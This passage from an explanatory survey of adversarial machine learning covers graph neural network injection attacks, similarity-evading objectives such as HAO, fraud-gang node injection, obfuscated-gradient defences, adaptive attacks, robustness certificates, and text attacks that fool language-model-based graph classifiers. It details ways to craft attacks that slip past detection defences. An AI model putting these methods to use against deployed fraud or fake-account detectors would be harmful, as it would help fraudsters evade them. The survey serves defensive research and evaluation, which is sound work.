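### Injected nodes that don't resemble their neighbours

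Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that, against a linear graph network without defences, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best edge attack, with an equal or smaller budget. Wherever an edge attack would link nodes u and v, an injection attacker can instead add a new node linked to both, choose its features to have the same effect on u, and then adjust them to do more harm. The comparison favours injection somewhat, because it counts a new node as one change even though the node brings two links.

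The freedom to choose features also makes the attack easier to detect. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared nodes by cosine similarity, which is negative if two nodes' feature lists point in broadly opposite directions. They proved that, for a node added in this way, optimising the features with PGD never raises its similarity to the target and tends to lower it. Linked nodes in these graphs usually resemble each other, so a defender can delete links between dissimilar nodes, for example those with a similarity of 0 or less.

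The attackers' answer is to include similarity in the objective. The harmonious adversarial objective (HAO) is:

minimise L_atk − λ · (average of h_u over the new nodes)

L_atk is the usual attack objective, which falls as the network makes worse errors. h_u is the cosine similarity between a new node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, and λ sets how much this similarity counts.

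Chen, Yang and colleagues added HAO to several attacks, including TDGIA, then the leading injection method. These are the accuracies of the best defence based on similarity, in per cent:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 74.9 | 93.2 | 70.8 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 64.5 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 57.0 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 49.4 |

Computers is a graph of products that people buy together, and Arxiv is a large citation graph. On Cora and Citeseer, the defence stopped TDGIA almost completely until the attack took similarity into account. With HAO, a larger λ makes the attack slightly weaker against a network with no defence.

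GANI doesn't use HAO, but its class-typical features may similarly protect the attack from defences. On Cora, a defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes was 78.4% accurate under GANI, only about one point better than the ordinary GCN. Fang and colleagues object that although HAO preserves similarity between neighbours, it may still disturb the degree distribution or produce features of the wrong type.

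### Nodes that carry text

The nodes in Cora are papers, but most injection attacks add new nodes as lists of numbers. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a real attacker would have to upload a fake paper. The defender would then convert its text into an embedding by a method the attacker may not know. This resembles the inverse mapping problem in malware research.

Lei and colleagues tried two direct solutions. One optimises a harmful embedding and uses a text-recovery model to turn it into words. The other asks GPT-3.5 to write a suitable paper, for instance one that seems to belong to several subjects at once. The table shows the lowest accuracy that each method achieved against a GCN on Cora, in per cent:

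| What the attacker injects | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2 |
| Embeddings, with no text | 31.1 |
| Text recovered from embeddings | 71.4 |
| Text recovered from embeddings made with HAO | 65.8 |
| Text written by GPT-3.5 | 80.8 |

Most of the damage disappears once the attacker has to supply text. Text recovered from the intended embeddings was incoherent, and its own embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended ones. HAO raised this similarity to 0.67 by keeping the intended embeddings closer to those of normal papers. GPT-3.5 wrote readable papers, but they did little damage.

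A third attack, WTGIA, uses embeddings in which each entry stands for a word, and generates the text with a language model. It balanced harm and readability better, but it worked poorly when the defender used a different kind of embedding. Classifiers based on large language models resisted these attacks much better.

Newer attacks change text and links together. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) presents BadGraph, which uses a language model to plan both kinds of change. On Cora, it reduced the accuracy of GraphSAGE, another common graph network, from 86.0% to 39.9%. Changing only the text reduced accuracy to 64.3%, and changing only the links reduced it to 70.2%. WTGIA reduced it only to 83.3%.

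Some newer classifiers combine a language model with a graph, and their weaknesses depend on whether they rely more on the text or the graph. *TrustGLM* (2025) found that models that rely more on text tend to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Structure attacks such as Nettack and PR-BCD substantially harmed some models but hardly affected others. One model's accuracy on a network of products fell by only 0.98% under PR-BCD.

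### Fraud gangs and fake accounts

Attackers have a clearer motive in fraud detection than in citation networks. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) simulated gangs that add nodes to a graph to make several of their members look honest at once. They used five real graphs covering spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. Most earlier methods generate new nodes in sequence, but their attack, MonTi, generates the features and links of all the new nodes together, so it can account for how these depend on one another. It outperformed the leading injection attacks.

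A fraudster may not need to add accounts or links. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey of detectors for social networks, describes attacks that make small, realistic changes to an account's metadata. These changes can significantly worsen detection without changing any links.

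## What happened when defences were tested properly

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack was weak. Biggio and colleagues found out which only because they tried a second attack on the neural network that had seemed safe. Many researchers who later proposed defences for image classifiers stopped testing too early, and researchers working on graphs made the same mistake a few years later.

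### Image defences that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defence would withstand an attacker who knew the network's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they left the attacker without a useful gradient to follow.

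Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. Changing a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 then has no effect, so the derivative is zero and PGD can't make progress. Athalye and colleagues still round the image when they compute the network's answer, but they compute the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial image.

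Other defences altered the image at random, so the gradient was different each time. The attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations. A third kind put the image through a long series of calculations in which the derivatives vanished or exploded. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the calculations leave unchanged.

These methods broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Under attack, the six classified at most 9% of images correctly.

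Adversarial training with PGD held up much better. It looks for the weights θ that solve this problem:

minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where no entry of δ exceeds ε

The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it. A network trained this way still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031.

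Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack's failure does not show that a defence is robust. One is that FGSM does better than PGD, or that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one. An attack with an unlimited budget can change the whole image and should always succeed, so failure on any image is another sign.

Even researchers who tested their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence, often tested too little. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences that had been tested this way. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

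### Image robustness in 2026

RobustBench, the most widely used leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 models with ordinary classifiers. These are the accuracies of the most robust model in each category, in per cent:

| Images and budget | Under attack | Without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
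|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.60 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28 | 95.51 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.00 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The first row uses about the same budget as the 2018 test, and the best accuracy under attack has risen from 47% to 75%. Progress seems to have slowed, since the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The scores are upper limits, because an attack designed for one of these models might lower its accuracy further than AutoAttack does.

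The last column overstates how much accuracy robust models lose, because the best ordinary models often differ from them in design. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of exactly the same design, the robust ones were still 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the category.

A perfect score on attacked CIFAR-10 images may be neither possible nor desirable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that existing methods will level off near 90%, however much computing power they use. People also score about 90% on these images, because the attack has changed roughly one in ten so much that its original label no longer fits.

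### How graph defences work

The simplest graph defence deletes suspicious links before training. Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as their integrated-gradient attack, after noticing that attacks tend to link dissimilar nodes. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index. For two articles, this is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If each article has 20 distinct words and they share five, the index is 5/35, or 0.14. The defence deletes every link whose index is below a chosen threshold.

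SVD-GCN is instead designed to detect suspicious links from the structure of the graph. Singular value decomposition splits the adjacency matrix into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, and SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest ones. Suppose a graph consists of two groups of ten nodes, and every node is linked to itself and to every other node in its group. Two patterns describe this graph exactly. If an attacker adds one link between the groups, the two strongest patterns of the altered graph give that link a strength of only about 0.19 instead of 1.

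ProGNN learns a new graph during training by alternating between improving the network's weights and adjusting the strength of every link. The new graph should stay close to the original, have few links, consist of a few strong patterns and connect nodes with similar features.

Other defences keep the graph but change how the network uses it:

- GNNGuard compares nodes by cosine similarity in every layer and filters out messages between dissimilar ones.
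- RGCN represents each feature as a range of likely values and gives less weight to uncertain features.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median.
- GRAND randomly erases features during training and teaches the network to give consistent answers anyway.

The median has a clear advantage over the average in the simplified network from the section on Nettack. After two hostile links, the target and its neighbours have the scores 1, 1, 0.5, −1 and −1. Their average is 0.10 and their median is 0.5. A third hostile link makes both negative, because the attacker then controls half of the values.

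Dai and colleagues tried dropping edges at random in 2018 and gained only about one point. Adversarial training also exists for graphs, but transductive experiments can make it look better than it is. A model that has trained on the unaltered test nodes and their links could memorise that graph and ignore any later changes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that this would give perfect robustness to evasion without teaching the model to handle an altered graph. They therefore train on part of the graph and keep the test nodes out of it.

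### Designing an attack for each defence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues extended the work on adaptive attacks to graphs, citing both Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues. They found 49 published defences, hardly any of which had been tested against an adaptive attack. The developers had usually run Nettack or Metattack on an undefended linear surrogate to choose link changes, then tried those changes on the defended model.

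Mujkanovic and colleagues selected seven defences before running any experiments: the Jaccard defence, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND. They left out adversarial training. The attacker knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence.

The Jaccard defence took about half an hour to break. An attacker who knows the threshold can add only links that pass it, for example by choosing articles from another class that share enough words with the target.

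SVD-GCN took three days. Nettack wastes its budget on links that the defence filters out, and the gradient through the decomposition is unstable. The attack therefore replaces the filtered version of the altered graph with an approximation:

filtered(A + δA) ≈ filtered(A) + δA ∘ W

Here A is the original graph, δA holds the changes, and W weights each possible change by how well it fits the graph's strongest patterns. This formula has a usable gradient, which leads the attacker to changes that will survive the filter, such as new links to well-connected nodes. The final test still uses the real defence, just as an attack on images can ignore a rounding step only when computing the gradient.

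SVD-GCN's developers had already tried their own adaptive attack, which even allowed fractional edges, but it did much less damage than the new one. On Cora-ML, the new attack reduced the model's accuracy to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges.

At first, the altered graph fooled ProGNN only if the model's training started from the same random numbers as the attacker's copy. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies with different random numbers and choosing one at random for each step of the attack. They also dropped a slow part of the training from these copies, and started one version of the attack from graph changes that had worked against an ordinary GCN.

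### How much robustness disappeared

Accuracy at a single budget can be misleading, so Mujkanovic and colleagues measured it at many budgets and combined the results into one score. For attacks on the whole graph, a defence scores 0% if it does no better than a classifier that ignores links, and 100% if its accuracy is perfect. For attacks on single nodes, the score reflects how many targets stay correctly classified as the budget grows.

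The adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the soft-median defence kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their developers had reported. The results also depended on the dataset. GRAND, for example, did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

Many of the defences had performed badly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned them to withstand the new attacks without losing accuracy on the original graph. They tuned the GCN in the same way, which may partly explain why it was hard to beat.

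Unlike robust image classifiers, the more robust graph models were also more accurate on unaltered data. This may only be because the defences added so little robustness, and according to the paper, stronger defences might reduce that accuracy.

### What this means for earlier rankings

A ranking of defences based on attacks copied from an undefended model mainly reflects which defences block the kinds of links those attacks tend to add. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tried each model's adaptive attacks on the other models. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model damaged it most. They published the altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences, but SVD-GCN would partly pass this test if the collection left out the graphs made to attack it.

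Rankings of attacks have a similar problem, because most come from tests on undefended networks. Adding links is usually the stronger attack on an ordinary GCN, but deleting them was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft-median defence. For single targets, the best method was usually a greedy search that tried every possible link flip on the defended model, and PGD and Nettack rarely beat it.

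The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues gives a more favourable view of defences. These are the shares of targets in Cora that the models misclassified after the attacker changed one edge, in per cent:

| Attack | GCN, fixed weights | GNNGuard, fixed weights | GCN, retrained | GNNGuard, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 6.3 | 15.5 | 6.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 30.0 | 7.5 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 33.5 | 7.5 |
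| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 32.8 | 8.9 |

GNNGuard stopped most of these attacks and left little difference between them. In the benchmark's tests of defended models on citation networks, the simple L¹D-RND attack was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. The more elaborate attacks did better mainly against models like those they were designed for.

Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed to get around each defence because they assumed that neither side knows the other's method. They ran one version of PR-BCD directly on the defended models, and it gave nearly the same results as the version that used a surrogate. Their results therefore suggest that GNNGuard is useful against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The 2022 tests are a better guide to what happens once attackers find out about a defence, as spammers did by sending test messages.

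The benchmark also shows why robustness scores should be checked alongside accuracy. On a Wikipedia network called Chameleon, no attack fooled GNNGuard, because GNNGuard had deleted every link. The score covers only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost by deleting the links. RUNG, the best defence on the Wikipedia networks, gave better evidence of robustness. Changing one edge fooled it on at most 2.7% of targets when its weights were fixed, compared with up to 70% for a GCN. But after retraining on the altered graph, RUNG's error rose to between 6% and 21%.

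### Certificates

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, adapted a voting-based certificate from image classification. The defender divides the training graph's links into groups, trains a separate network on each group and classifies each node by the networks' vote. A fixed formula assigns each link to a group based only on the features of the two nodes it joins, so adding or deleting a link affects just one group and can change at most one vote per node.

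Suppose 20 networks vote on the subject of an article. Thirteen choose genetics, six choose chemistry and one chooses physics. Each link the attacker changes can at worst move one vote from genetics to chemistry, which reduces the lead by two:

| Links changed | Votes for genetics | Votes for chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |

The prediction is safe against any three changes. In general, the certificate covers a number of changes equal to half the winner's lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the links, so the certificate holds against any attack method.

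The certificate can cover at most half as many changes as there are groups, so larger guarantees require more groups. Image datasets are large enough to divide this way. With 1,000 groups, the method guarantees correct answers on half of the CIFAR-10 test images even if an attacker changes 392 training labels. Graph datasets are much smaller. When Gosch, Chen and colleagues divided the labels of Cora-ML into 80 groups, accuracy fell from about 79% to around 40%. With 281 groups, each had only four labelled articles on average, too few to cover all seven subjects.

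Dividing the links into more than 50 groups leaves hardly any in each group, so the networks do no better than a classifier that ignores links. Such a classifier is already immune to changes in the links, which makes the certificate pointless.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues address this by adding predicted labels and links to each group. They spread labels from nodes to their neighbours, train a network on the result, and add its most confident predictions as further labels. A similar step predicts missing links. All predictions for a group come from that group's own data, so a poisoned link or label still affects only one vote. They report much stronger guarantees on several datasets with competitive accuracy, and describe the method as the first effective certificate against both kinds of poisoning for node classification.

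The guarantee holds only if the node features are genuine and the attacker adds no nodes, so it doesn't cover fake accounts. It also ensures only that the prediction stays the same, even if it was wrong to begin with or the changes should have altered it.

Certificates against evasion often use randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common prediction. Most pairs of nodes in a graph have no link, so even a small chance of flipping each pair can add too many links. In Cora, which has only about 5,000 links, a 1% chance would add about 37,000. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) accounts for this sparsity by using different probabilities for adding and deleting links. The amount of computation its certificate requires doesn't grow with the size of the graph.

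An attacker can also try to weaken a certificate. EvA, a genetic search by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, can look for edge flips that reduce the number of certified predictions. In the voting example, moving two votes would cut the lead of genetics to 11 to 8, and the defender could certify only one further change instead of three. The original proof remains correct, but a defender who sees only the altered graph can't use it.

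### Models that combine graphs and language

Some newer models classify nodes in graphs they have never trained on, using the text attached to each node. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGAR*, attacked 13 of them. Some use a graph network to make the prediction. Others give the graph to a large language model, either as a written description or as tokens that encode it. The table shows the average relative fall in accuracy, in per cent:

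| What the attacker changes | Graph network | Language model, graph as text | Language model, graph as tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 18.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Text of existing nodes | 8.3 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Adds nodes with text | 19.2 | 0.7 | 7.0 |

Language models largely withstood changes to the links, probably because they still had the target's own text to use. Some became more accurate. One version of Llama's accuracy rose from 39.8% to as much as 47.5% on a network of history books, which suggests that it had not been using the links well. Stronger language models withstood changes to links better but were more vulnerable to changes in text.

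In the text attack, another language model rewrote 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes' texts to suggest a different class. These rates average 23%, and the language models lost about 21% of their accuracy, so nearly every rewritten text must have worked. The rewritten texts were similar to the originals in length and fluency, but some may really have changed subject, so some of the errors may be reasonable answers.

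Zhang and colleagues also tested the Jaccard defence and GNNGuard on Cora and Citeseer. Neither helped consistently, and GNNGuard made the graph-network models much less accurate on unaltered graphs. A fixed similarity threshold may not suit a graph the model has never trained on.

All these attacks came from a GCN surrogate or a general prompt, so they don't show how the models would cope with adaptive attacks. A stronger attack has already done more damage. BadGraph, which changes text and links together, cut the accuracy of the language model DeepSeek on Cora by 76.3%, according to *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*

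Using a language model only to prepare text for a graph network seems safer against text attacks. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) found that poisoned text had a limited effect on such systems. On Pubmed, the best language models still placed articles on the same subject close together after the attack. Changing the links did more harm than poisoning the text, as it had with the graph networks in *ZeroGAR*.
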